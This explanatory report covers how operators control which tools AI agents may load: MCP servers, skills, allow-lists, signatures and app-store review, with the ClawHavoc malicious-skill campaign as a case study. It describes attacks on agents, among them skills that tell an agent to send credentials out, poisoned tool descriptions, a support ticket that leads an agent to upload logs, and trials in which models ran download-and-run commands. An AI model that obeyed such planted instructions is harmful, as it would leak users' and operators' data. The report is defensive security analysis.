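# Allow-lists, signatures, reputation and runtime limits: how to decide which tools an AI agent may use

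## What does an AI agent's tool get when it is installed?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model alone produces only text, so it needs tools to read a file, query a database or send a message. A tool, in the broad sense, is anything an agent can call or load to act or to learn something. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does. Few operators write all their own tools. They take many from marketplaces, which are public catalogues for finding and installing tools. Almost anybody can publish on the open ones, so the publisher (the person, company or account that releases a tool) is often a stranger to the operator.

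Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, describe how browser extension stores and package registries (public libraries of ready-made code) started out open, then added signatures, publisher verification and reputation systems after attackers began exploiting them. Agent marketplaces are newer, and their tools can often access more of a user's machine and accounts than a browser extension can.

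### How an agent calls a tool

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that dates from November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers functions to agents over this protocol. (The protocol's own documents use "tool" for a single function of this kind.)

The documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026) uses a weather server as its worked example. The application that hosts the model, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, connects to each server the user has set up and requests a list of its functions. For each function, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs. The application combines the lists and makes them available to the model. When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model produces a request that names the function and the city, the application sends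 it to the right server, and the answer is added to the conversation as text for the model to read. A server can also change its functions later and notify the application, which then typically fetches the new list.

The model chooses which function to call based on the publisher's description. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) calls tools "model-controlled". It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but lets each application decide how to provide that control. According to Gaire and colleagues, human approval in the host application is the main defence against a harmful call, and often the only one.

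### Where the code runs, and with whose access

A local MCP server runs as a process on the user's machine, commonly with the user's privileges. Unless something confines it, it can open any file the user can, even if the model hasn't requested anything. A remote MCP server runs on its provider's machines and cannot read the user's disk by itself. It receives what the agent sends it, plus any access the user grants to an outside account, such as a mailbox. Gaire and colleagues relay a warning that people confuse the two and so misjudge what they are exposing.

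Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the provider of a remote server can rewrite its tool descriptions at any time, without any action by the user. A local server changes only when the user installs an update, so the user has a chance to check what is new, though Schneider adds that few people do.

A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions, SKILL.md, and often scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three loading stages. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of every installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the full instructions. If those instructions mention other files or scripts, the agent opens or runs them as needed. When it runs a script, it sees only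 the output, not the source code.

A skill therefore needs no running program of its own, because the agent does the work with its own shell, files and network connection. How much access this gives the skill depends on where the agent runs. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs inside a sandbox (a confined environment) on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the local user's full privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unless the user turns on its isolation modes. An author may list in SKILL.md which tools the skill should use, but the standard does not require anyone to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents does not.

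A plugin is a package that adds skills, MCP servers or commands to an agent in one installation. Each part runs where that type of component normally runs, so one approval can install both instructions for the agent and a local program with the user's privileges. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 were different. They ran only on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations in a declared list, and had to be reviewed before OpenAI published them.

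### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Suppose an engineer installs a calendar skill in a coding agent to find free slots and book meetings. The engineer also uses the agent to deploy software, so the session holds credentials for the company's cloud account. The skill doesn't need those credentials, but the installation process doesn't block its access to them.

Any tool an agent loads can use the access the agent's session already holds, which is called ambient authority. If a calendar skill's instructions say to attach "environment settings" to a diagnostic report and send it to a web address, the agent can comply because it can read the session's cloud credentials and reach the network. The skill's publisher needs no access of its own to the cloud account, because the skill uses the agent's.

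Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate access. A server can also be a confused deputy. Schneider observes that MCP does not by itself identify which user made a request, so a server with broad privileges may act for different users without distinguishing between them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes another variant, in which an attacker exploits a server that relays requests to an outside service and obtains authorisation codes without the user's proper consent.

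In early 2026, a weather skill called rankaj used its ambient authority to read the configuration file where the agent kept its credentials and post the contents to an outside address. *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit by the security firm Koi, documents the case. The skill read the file with JavaScript, but a written instruction to the agent might also have worked, depending on the model. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which some models followed malicious skill instructions that others resisted.

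An operator therefore cannot judge a tool's risk from the tool alone. A calendar skill poses little risk in an agent that can access only one calendar, but serious risk in an agent that also has cloud credentials. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) likewise write that when servers are combined, risk "is a property of the session, not of any single server".

The user's approval does little to narrow the access a tool gets. At installation the user sees a description and perhaps the text of SKILL.md. According to Li and colleagues' analysis of the framework, approving the skill allows it every action open to the agent, in all later sessions, even if the skill's content changes. They call the difference between what the user sees and what the user grants the consent gap. In December 2025 security researchers used this gap to run live ransomware through a skill.

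### Harm without malicious code

Most software checks look for dangerous code. For agents, the text matters too, because the model reads tool descriptions and skill instructions and acts on them. In an attack called tool poisoning, an attacker writes a function's description to include instructions for the model to do something with a different tool. The function can look harmless, and its code may contain no fault.

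Databases had a similar problem with user input being mistaken for commands, which programmers fixed by sending the two through separate channels. Skills have no such separation. Li and colleagues stress that the model receives both the author's instructions and the material a skill fetches while running as natural-language text, and processes them in the same way.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill called money-radar that made money through referral links, without stealing passwords or running a virus. It posed as an adviser on overseas banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about sixty products from an outside website before answering any financial question, and always to use the referral links on that list. The user received paid promotion presented as advice. The publisher could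 change the recommended products at any time by editing the list, without touching the installed skill.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's machine and can execute shell commands, change files and use the network. Its users find skills on a marketplace called ClawHub. In the last days of January 2026, attackers began to fill ClawHub with their own skills, in a campaign that the security firm Koi named ClawHavoc.

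The skills had ordinary names and purposes, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, stock-price lookups and automatic updaters. Some names were misspellings of ClawHub, meant to catch typing errors. The documentation was long and professional, with a "Prerequisites" section claiming that the skill needed a helper program. Windows users were told to download an archive from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and open it with a password, which kept antivirus programs from looking inside.

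Mac users got a line to paste into the terminal. The line displayed a plausible installer address and hid the real command in an encoded string. That command fetched a script that downloaded a program, removed the mark macOS uses to recognise downloaded files, and ran the program. Koi identified it as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, the keys programmers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than sixty kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

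The uploaded files contained almost no code. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), an analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes one such skill that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool and that no antivirus engine flagged. In the analysis's words, "The malware is the workflow." The main trick relied mainly on getting the user to run the installer by hand, and restrictions on the agent's own actions do not cover a command that its user pastes into a terminal.

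Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw bot and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Koi published the result on 1 February. Four days later, Antiy CERT, part of the Chinese security company Antiy, reported in *ClawHavoc* that twelve accounts had uploaded 1,184 malicious packages. Two of those accounts uploaded nine tenths of the total, with 677 packages from hightower6eu and 390 from the other.

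By the time of Antiy CERT's report, the only condition for publishing a skill on the marketplace was a GitHub account at least one week old. OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, an early page of the project's documentation, presents the rule as a way to "slow down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors". Beyond that, the marketplace relied on user reports. It hid any skill with more than three reports from different people until a moderator reviewed it.

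The counts of malicious skills differ widely, mostly because the teams counted different things on different days. Koi counted 341 among the skills on offer around 1 February. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counts uploads, with 28 skills between 27 and 29 January and then 386 from seven accounts by 2 February. Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's historical repository, which probably explains most of its higher count of 1,184. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight*, the marketplace's public GitHub repository is in effect a backup, and skills stayed there after the OpenClaw team had removed them from the marketplace. The live catalogue held 3,498 skills when Antiy CERT reported, but the 1,184 came from the historical repository, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that a third of ClawHub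 was malicious.

Koi's own total rose to 824 by 16 February, while the catalogue grew past 10,700. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, identified only 49 as likely malicious. That low count could reflect a snapshot taken before the mass upload or after the busiest accounts were removed, or a stricter standard of proof. Near-identical copies also inflate the larger totals. For example, hightower6eu published 28 versions of one automatic updater. The twelve accounts are a better guide to the number of attackers than the 1,184 packages, but even twelve may be too high, since OpenSourceMalware found links between two of the accounts.

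The number of victims is unknown. Antiy CERT recorded 14,285 downloads of sixty packages from a single account, but a download does not show that anyone followed the instructions. On 17 May 2026, after the clean-up and after ClawHub had added automated scanning, an account published two more skills with the same kind of false prerequisite. Unit 42 found both available for download.

### Four ways a tool can go wrong

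Malicious publishers carried out the ClawHavoc campaign. According to Antiy CERT, they registered as developers and uploaded skills they had made for the purpose. Li and colleagues write that the campaign "compromised" at least 1,184 skills, though that word might wrongly suggest that the attackers had tampered with legitimate ones.

An honest publisher can also lose control of an account or a code repository. Whoever takes it over inherits the publisher's name and good reputation, and can send a harmful update to everyone who has already installed the tool. A check on the publisher's identity would not detect the takeover, because the identity stays the same.

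Many of the skills that VirusTotal flagged in early February were carelessly written but showed no sign of ill intent. They had passwords in their code, ran commands unsafely or requested more access than the task required. Such a tool does its job, but an attacker who finds the weakness can exploit it. The usual remedy is to repair the tool, whereas a malicious one should be banned.

A well-built tool that does what it promises can still break a particular operator's rules. For example, a translation tool may send documents to its maker's server. Most users have no objection, but a hospital whose patient records may not leave its own network cannot allow it. Inspecting the tool alone would not reveal the problem, because the rule exists only in the hospital's policy.

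### When each check acts

In store review, a marketplace's staff or automated systems examine a tool before publication and decide whether to list it. The publisher signs the tool at release, and the installing software verifies the signature at installation to confirm that the file comes from the holder of a certain key and has not changed since it was signed. A scanner, a program that checks whether a tool is dangerous, can run before publication, at installation, and again later on tools already in use. An allow-list, which lists the only items the operator permits, applies mainly at installation. A tool's record, meaning its age, downloads, ratings and past behaviour, also informs the decision to install, and it grows only as other people use the tool. A runtime policy applies while the tool runs, permitting or refusing each file access, network connection or call.

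## What does an allow-list stop, and what does it miss?

During the ClawHavoc campaign, a skill stayed available on ClawHub until enough people reported it. An agent with an allow-list instead refuses every tool its operator hasn't listed, including tools nobody has reported.

An operator can use an allow-list without knowing how attacks work. It would have kept out even the ClawHavoc skill that no antivirus engine flagged, because no one had approved it. Marketplace growth doesn't weaken the list either, since an operator who had approved twenty skills before ClawHub grew rapidly in February 2026 would still have had twenty afterwards. The drawback is that users have to wait for useful tools or go without them.

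An allow-list is easier to audit than a scanner. An auditor can read the list and compare it with what is on the machine, but auditing a scanner means measuring how often its verdicts are wrong.

### Application allow-listing on ordinary computers

Companies controlled ordinary programs this way long before they had agents. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) described the practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*. Application allow-listing permits only known good programs, so unlike antivirus software, it doesn't have to recognise a program as bad to block it. They judged that it can be significantly more effective than antivirus software against unknown malware.

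What an allow-list stops depends largely on how it identifies a program. If it approves a folder, any malicious file someone puts there will run. If it approves a filename, an attacker can give a malicious file the same name. Approving a publisher's digital signature is stronger and needs little upkeep, but it lets in everything the publisher has signed, including old versions with known flaws. The most exact method is to approve a file's cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them.

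Hashes also need the most upkeep, because every patch produces a new one. If staff add the new hash late, the patched program stops working. If they forget to remove the old hash, the vulnerable version can still run. Most products therefore let administrators name trusted updaters, such as the company's patch-management program, and will automatically approve whatever those updaters install. This saves work, but the list then depends on the updater being trustworthy.

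Sedgewick and colleagues advised organisations to start in an audit mode, which records unapproved programs without blocking them, and to assign dedicated staff to the list. They strongly recommended allow-listing for high-risk computers with restricted functions. They considered it generally infeasible for home and small-office machines, because nobody manages those machines centrally. Many people run personal agents such as OpenClaw on machines like these.

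The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes widely used security controls, has separate allow-listing requirements for programs, code libraries and scripts. Control 2.7, which covers scripts, requires organisations to let only authorised scripts run, using measures such as digital signatures and version control, and to reassess the arrangement at least twice a year. An organisation whose last assessment is more than six months old scores zero.

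A Python script inside a skill fits that control, but the SKILL.md file beside it fits less well because it is ordinary text. In April 2026 CIS extended its controls to agent tools with its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026). According to CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol*, the guide requires company allow-lists, a recorded baseline of what each server offers, and default refusal of any new capability.

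### How an agent checks the list

Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* explains the procedure in Claude Code. The list doesn't install anything. A user, a plugin or the organisation first adds an MCP server, and Claude Code then runs three checks before loading it:

1. It combines the allow-lists and deny-lists from all the settings that apply, including the user's own.
2. It compares the server with the deny-list. Any match blocks the server, and no other setting can override the block.
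3. It compares the server with the allow-list. If an allow-list exists and the server doesn't match it, Claude Code refuses to load the server.

An allow-list entry can identify a server by its web address, launch command or name. The address is the useful identifier for a remote server, and an entry can use a wildcard to cover a whole domain. The launch command is the useful identifier for a local server, and it must match exactly, with every argument in the same order. The name is only a label the user chooses, so a user can call any server "github". Anthropic warns that a name entry is "not a security control". Once the allow-list contains a command entry, Claude Code ignores name matches for local servers, and an address entry has the same effect for remote ones.

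Matching exact commands lets an administrator control a program's arguments as well as the program itself. One of Anthropic's sample allow-list entries permits the Model Context Protocol project's file server with the argument ".", which gives it access to the current folder. A sample deny-list entry in GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* blocks the same program with the argument "/", which would give it access to the whole disk.

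Exact matching is safer on an allow-list than on a deny-list. If a user leaves out one optional flag, the command no longer matches. An allow-list then refuses the command, which is safe though annoying, but a deny-list lets it through.

Some products also apply rules to individual actions. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, reads such rules from the same managed settings file as its server lists. GitHub's sample file forbids reading the folder where programmers keep their login keys, and requires a person's fresh approval before the agent uploads code with `git push`. Amp's *Enterprise Managed Settings* lets administrators of that coding agent allow or block shell commands by pattern. Claude Code's permission rules can name a single function, so an operator can allow a server's read functions and still require approval for those that change something. These rules check the command the agent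 requests, which may differ from what the program does when it runs.

### One entry, matched three ways

GitHub's sample settings include this allow-list entry for Playwright, a server that lets an agent control a web browser:

`{ "serverCommand": ["npx", "@playwright/mcp@latest"] }`

The program npx downloads a package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code, and runs it. The ending "@latest" selects the newest release. The entry therefore fixes which package runs but not what the package contains. An administrator could try to approve the same server by its name, by this command, or by the hash of a release that someone has reviewed:

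| What the list holds | A different program that a user labels "playwright" | The approved package under another label | The package's next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "playwright" | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| The launch command above | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| The hash of one reviewed release | Refused | Allowed | Refused until someone approves its hash |

The hash row is hypothetical for these products. Copilot's and Claude Code's MCP lists accept addresses, commands and names, but not hashes. Amp approves a package by name, and the approval covers any version, according to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*. An administrator can get closer to a hash check in Copilot or Claude Code by putting a fixed version number in the launch command, but must still rely on npm to deliver the same file for that version. Copilot can also tie a plugin marketplace to one exact commit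 of its code repository. A remote server gives the operator no file to hash, so the list can match only its address. The agent lists are looser than the best practice of 2015, and an approved tool can change without losing its approval.

A server can match an approved command exactly and still load unapproved code. Claude Code does not compare environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. Anthropic notes that some of them change what Node, the program that runs JavaScript servers, loads at startup. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that the organisation define the whole server in a managed file. Amp refuses any server that sets such variables. It also blocks launch options that add extra packages or fetch the code from somewhere other than the normal package registry.

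### GitHub's two methods

GitHub first offered an allow-list in the form of a private registry, a catalogue of approved servers. The customer hosts the catalogue, and an administrator gives GitHub its address and selects "Registry only". When the feature reached the standard version of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) editor in November 2025, it compared remote servers by name and address, but local servers by name only. In *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, GitHub advised strict organisations to list only remote servers.

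GitHub now recommends a different method. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes the registry as a preview feature that is "not prioritized for development" and matches servers only by name or ID. Users can get around this check by editing a configuration file, for example by putting an approved server's ID above the command that launches a different program.

The recommended method is the managed settings file, to which GitHub added MCP allow-lists in August 2026. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) says that the Copilot app, the command-line version and VS Code enforce them. The lists identify a server by its address or launch command, so changing its label no longer gets it past the list. VS Code checks the address or command again after filling in any variables, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. Since version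 1.145, the managed list also outranks the registry, so VS Code blocks a server that appears in the registry but not on the managed list.

Claude Code's lists work in much the same way, but their default is weaker. Claude Code merges the organisation's allow-list with the user's own, so users can approve any server they like unless the administrator also turns on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. For tighter control, an organisation can deploy a set of servers that users cannot add to. Several kinds of server skip the allow-list check, including those built into Claude Code and most of those the organisation supplies itself.

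### When the list cannot be reached

Amp takes the strictest approach. The machine that starts a server first checks it against the company's registry, and if the machine can't reach the registry, it blocks every server it would have started. An outage therefore blocks approved servers along with unapproved ones. Amp's website checks the remote servers that users add in its settings, so those servers all stay blocked if the company keeps its registry on a private network that the website can't reach.

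Copilot normally updates its settings about once an hour and stores a copy, which GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* explains is applied at startup even without a network connection. Developers can work offline under the last known policy, but a server that the company recently banned may still start on a machine that hasn't received the change. Administrators can require a fresh download of the settings at every start. If the download fails, VS Code disables Copilot's features until it succeeds.

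A policy does not restrict a machine that has never received it. Companies can distribute Copilot's settings as a file on each computer, and GitHub warns that computers without the file have no restrictions. The software on such a computer cannot detect that a list exists, so the missing list does not stop it from running.

### Tools installed outside the list

Each of these lists applies only in software that enforces it. Copilot's list does not cover MCP servers defined in a code repository's custom agent profiles, and GitHub suggests a firewall for those instead. VS Code can also run Claude and Codex agents, which can't enforce Copilot's managed settings, so Microsoft disables these agents by default wherever those settings apply. Since version 1.147, administrators can permit them, but their sessions run without Copilot's MCP controls.

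The MCP lists also don't cover skills, because skills are not servers. Copilot can restrict which marketplaces plugins come from, and that covers skills inside plugins. It doesn't stop a user from copying a skill's folder by hand.

Users sometimes have a reason to look for a way around an allow-list. When an organisation blocks a server that someone already uses in Claude Code, the server disappears from the user's list without warning, so Anthropic advises administrators to tell people in advance. Sedgewick and colleagues expected some users to bypass any control that was easy to bypass.

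The usual reply is to manage the whole computer, so that employees cannot install another agent or change the settings. This works well on a machine with a fixed set of programs, but less well for software developers, who need Node and Python, because an approved copy of Python can run an unapproved MCP server. Some allow-listing products can judge individual scripts, but others can only permit or block an entire scripting language. Logging helps where these controls fall short. Claude Code can record which servers people use, and a company can check those records for tools its staff want and consider approving them.

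### Approved tools that do harm

A server can be on the list and still be unsafe if the person who approved it relied on weak evidence. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that the official MCP registry asks publishers only to prove that they own a code repository or web domain, and doesn't require anyone to review the code. They also found two packages named slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2 when Slack had no official server. An administrator who assumed that either came from Slack would have put a third party's program on the list.

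Cline, which makes another coding agent with an allow-list, advises companies to read a server's source code, examine its permissions and check that someone maintains it before they approve it. A company can do this for the few dozen tools its staff request, but not for a whole marketplace.

Careful review still doesn't prevent misuse of a sound tool. In an example from Errico and colleagues, a customer writes in a support ticket that fixing the problem requires collecting all the logs from the data warehouse and uploading them to a certain address. An AI support agent that reads the ticket may treat this as part of its task. The ticket, warehouse and file-upload servers could all be on the allow-list, and each would be working as its maker intended. An agent can also cause harm with no attacker involved, for instance by exposing a password while it tries to fix an error.

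An allow-list determines which tools an agent has, and other controls must govern how it uses them. A short list helps because the agent in this example could not have sent the logs anywhere without an approved way to upload files. Rules on individual actions can reduce the risk further. But the upload server was approved before the ticket existed, and that approval does not distinguish a proper upload from a theft.

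### Safe alone, risky together

The support-ticket example needs several tools, and a reviewer who examines each one separately may see nothing wrong. Suppose one skill only reads expense files and another only posts to a web service. An agent with both can read a file and send it out.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such pairs are on ClawHub. The researchers tried to download 5,128 skills and obtained 1,520. They used a program to search each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network, handling credentials and starting other programs. They then defined ten forbidden combinations. For example, they counted reading files and sending data as a possible route for data theft, and sending data, writing files and starting programs as a possible way to install malware.

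The program found that 869 skills had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 possible pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%), the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone. Nearly three quarters of the flagged pairs could read files and send data.

Most of the flags were false alarms. The program matched ordinary words as well as code, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" could count as a sign of handling credentials. The team sampled 200 flags, twenty for each forbidden combination. Two language models labelled each one, and a person made the final decision. After weighting for how often each combination occurs, the team estimated that 18.2% of the flags were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

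One pair can match several combinations, so the estimated share of risky pairs depends on whether a pair's matches are all right or all wrong together. If they are, the estimate is 18.2% of 22.25%, or about 4% of all pairs. Without that assumption, the same sample implies that at most 6.78% of pairs are risky. At 4%, a user who picked ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs, with nearly two of them risky on average. Real users don't pick at random, and the study doesn't measure which skills people install together.

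The estimate depends on one human auditor, who saw the models' labels before deciding and never overruled them when the models agreed with each other. The study also assumes that all installed skills share one session with no barriers between them. In many such sessions, the agent already has a shell that can read files and reach the network before it loads any skill, so the pair of skills adds little to what the agent can do.

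A control test by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. They asked six DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models to download and run a program, and changed only the skills in the model's instructions. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills, and 11 of 18 with a pair that formed the forbidden combination. The models had no working tools, so the test measured only their willingness. Three Claude models that did have tools also differed in their willingness. Given a similar request in nine trials each, Haiku 4.5 issued the full download-and-run command every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

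The 4% figure therefore matters most to operators who have removed the agent's general shell and given each tool only the access it needs. Two tools can then enable a theft that neither would allow alone, because the agent can carry data from one to the other.

Wang and colleagues propose that the installer check each new skill against everything already installed. It would block the skill if it completed a combination of capabilities that the team rates as critical, and warn the user about less severe combinations. The check takes less than a millisecond, but with the present search program it would mostly block harmless skills, because the auditor confirmed at most a quarter of the sampled matches for any critical combination.

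Operators can also approve sets of tools instead of single ones. Copilot's managed lists can differ by team, so a company could let its accountants use a server that reads the internal accounts and let only its marketing staff use one that posts to outside websites.

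## Can a store review every tool before it is published?

An operator's allow-list covers the few dozen tools its staff want, while an app store approves software in advance for all its customers. Apple's App Store is the best-known attempt to do this for every item. Apple says it evaluated more than 9.1 million new apps and updates in 2025 (*The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions*, 2026).

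### The parts of an app store

Developers first have to say who they are. This gives the store an account to close and makes it harder for a banned developer to come back, but it doesn't show whether an app is safe.

Automated systems and human reviewers then examine the app. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes in the Play store, and repeats checks after publication. Apple's software looks for malicious patterns, compares similar apps and flags suspicious changes in updates, so its reviewers can focus on doubtful cases.

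A sandbox on the phone limits the damage if review misses something. It gives each app its own storage and makes the app ask for access to photos, contacts or location, so a harmful game can't simply open a banking app's files. A skill in an unconfined agent has no such barrier, so a mistake in review can do the user more harm.

Stores can also remove an app after publication. Delisting stops new downloads but leaves the copies people already have, so the phone must have a separate way to disable them. On Android, a built-in scanner called Play Protect checks installed apps from any source. In 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play, and either warned users or blocked the apps.

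### What the yearly totals show

Apple rejected over 2 million submissions in 2025, or about 22% of those it evaluated. The rejections included more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. Apple also closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments. Google kept over 1.75 million apps out of its store that year and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

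These totals show that the stores stop a great deal, but not what share of harmful apps they stop, which also depends on how many got in unnoticed. Not every rejected app is malware. Apple cited privacy violations in over 443,000 submissions, and rejected over 371,000 for being spam, copying other apps or misleading users in other ways.

The fall in Google's totals is hard to interpret. Google blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023, 2.36 million in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, while its account bans fell from 333,000 to 158,000 and then to 80,000. Google presents the 2025 figures as evidence that its checks discourage attackers. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* likewise suggests that fewer malicious apps are reaching review. But the count of blocked apps would also fall if attackers got better at passing the checks. Google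 has also expanded the automatic warnings that developers see before they submit an app, which probably lowers the count by preventing some rejections of honest developers' apps.

In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that it had approved as ordinary games or utilities and that their developers had then changed to commit financial fraud. At least that many got through, since the figure includes only the apps Apple found. In the same year Apple rejected just over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. The two categories differ too much to give a detection rate, but the figures suggest that Apple catches many deceptive apps only after approving them.

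A store could estimate how much it misses by thoroughly examining a random sample of its published apps. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale for agent skills in *Beyond Maliciousness*. They read every file in 140 skills that their scan had marked benign and found no missed threats. Because the sample was small, up to about 2.1% of the skills marked benign could still contain threats, at 95% confidence. Neither Apple's nor Google's yearly report gives such an estimate.

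### Three ways past the reviewers

In 2015, attackers got malicious code into the App Store through honest developers. They altered copies of Xcode, the program used to build iPhone apps, to insert hidden code into every app built with them. Some developers in China got these copies from file-sharing services because downloading Xcode from Apple was slow there.

The infected apps, including a version of the messaging service WeChat, sent information about the user's phone to the attackers' servers. Researchers named the malware XcodeGhost. Apple's identity checks couldn't catch the malware, because the developers were who they claimed to be and didn't know about the code. Apple's reviewers missed it as well. According to Apple emails made public in 2021 during a lawsuit by Epic Games, about 128 million users were affected.

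In 2020, Apple's automated scanning missed malware that antivirus companies already knew about. Apple scans most Mac software distributed outside its store, a process called notarisation, and macOS by default blocks programs that haven't passed. That August, a student, Peter Dantini, found a website offering a fake Adobe Flash Player update that Apple had notarised. The security researcher Patrick Wardle identified it as Shlayer, a common program for installing unwanted advertising software. Apple revoked the developer's certificate, but within days the site was offering newly notarised copies under a different developer's name.

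A more recent group of apps turned malicious only after Apple had approved them. On 30 November 2026, Hussein Saleh, a security researcher, searched the App Store for "ads manager". The top result, above the real Ads Manager from Facebook's parent company, Meta, was a paid advertisement for a two-week-old app with no ratings. In *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads* (2026), Saleh traced 19 such apps, released within 12 days. Apple had approved them as harmless tools, including a shop ledger and a collection of quotes. A remote switch then turned each one into a fake Ads Manager that opened Facebook's real login page and stole the user's session.

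The phone's sandbox offered little protection because users logged in inside the fake app themselves. Saleh had tested the same scheme in 2025 with a Meta account created for the purpose, and its advertising account disappeared within two to four hours. According to reports collected in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026), Apple removed the apps Saleh had found in 2025 but closed the report as out of scope. Apple removed the 19 new apps a day after Saleh published the findings.

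A network of apps for making sexual deepfakes used a similar switch. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation that linked the network to more than 400 web domains and apps, many of them disguised as language tutors or fitness coaches. Each newly downloaded app contacted the network's server, which decided whether to show that user the explicit version. One trigger appeared to be arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms, which a reviewer would have had no reason to do.

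Apple tightened its rules against such deception on 16 October 2026, according to *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026). Tsai points out that Apple's rules already banned this behaviour, and argues that review can't defend against it. The fake ad managers reached the store the next month, which supports Tsai's argument. A reviewer can judge only the version of an app that the publisher's server shows them. Skills that fetch content from an outside website, as money-radar did, have the same weakness.

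### Android's identity checks

Google is now applying its app store's identity check to Android apps that people get elsewhere. Developers must verify their identity with Google and register their apps, or people will not be able to install the apps through the normal process on certified Android devices. As of late November 2026, the rule applies at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, where it took effect on 30 September. In January 2027 Google will begin extending it to every country, first at seven large distributors and then, over several months, to all other sources (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

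Google's main argument is that anonymity lets people who have been caught start again. Google's *Android developer verification* reports over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources (apps installed from outside the official store) than on Google Play. But Google Play also reviews apps and removes bad ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from knowing who the developers are.

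Independent developers object to the fee, the demand for government identification and having to register with Google even if they never use its store. EFF, a US digital-rights group, expects volunteers, small teams and people who publish under pseudonyms to stop making Android apps. It gives the example of a developer of a private-network app for dissidents, who has to trust Google not to give their name to a government. EFF also warns that governments can press a central gatekeeper to block apps they dislike.

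F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source apps, warned that registration could effectively close it (Ticong, 2025, *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*). About 40 organisations, including F-Droid, Proton and the Tor Project, complained in an open letter that Google is extending its control to places where it has no legitimate role (TechRadar, *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google to reverse*).

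Google has since made some concessions. Students and hobbyists can use an account without a fee or identity check, though they can share their apps with only 50 authorised devices. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps if they turn on a hidden setting, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and click through several warnings. The wait probably helps against scammers who rush their victims, such as callers who talk someone through an installation. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, overstates the case while this route exists when it says that Google will block all unregistered apps. But the campaign notes that Google delivers the route through its Play Services and could withdraw it without an Android update.

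According to Google, registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installations. But apps with few users barely affect that figure, and those are the apps the critics fear losing.

### How many reviewers would ClawHub need?

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) estimates that ClawHub had 33,399 skills in March 2026 and reports a count of 65,175 in June, 91 days later. That is a net increase of about 349 a day. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes to read a skill's instructions and scripts, reviewing the new skills would take about 175 hours a day. The store would need 22 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week, or 31 working five days a week.

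The 30-minute review time is an assumption. A page of plain instructions would take less time, while a skill with several scripts could take much longer. At the same rate, Apple's 9.1 million yearly submissions would need roughly 2,400 full-time reviewers, so a well-funded marketplace could conceivably hire 31.

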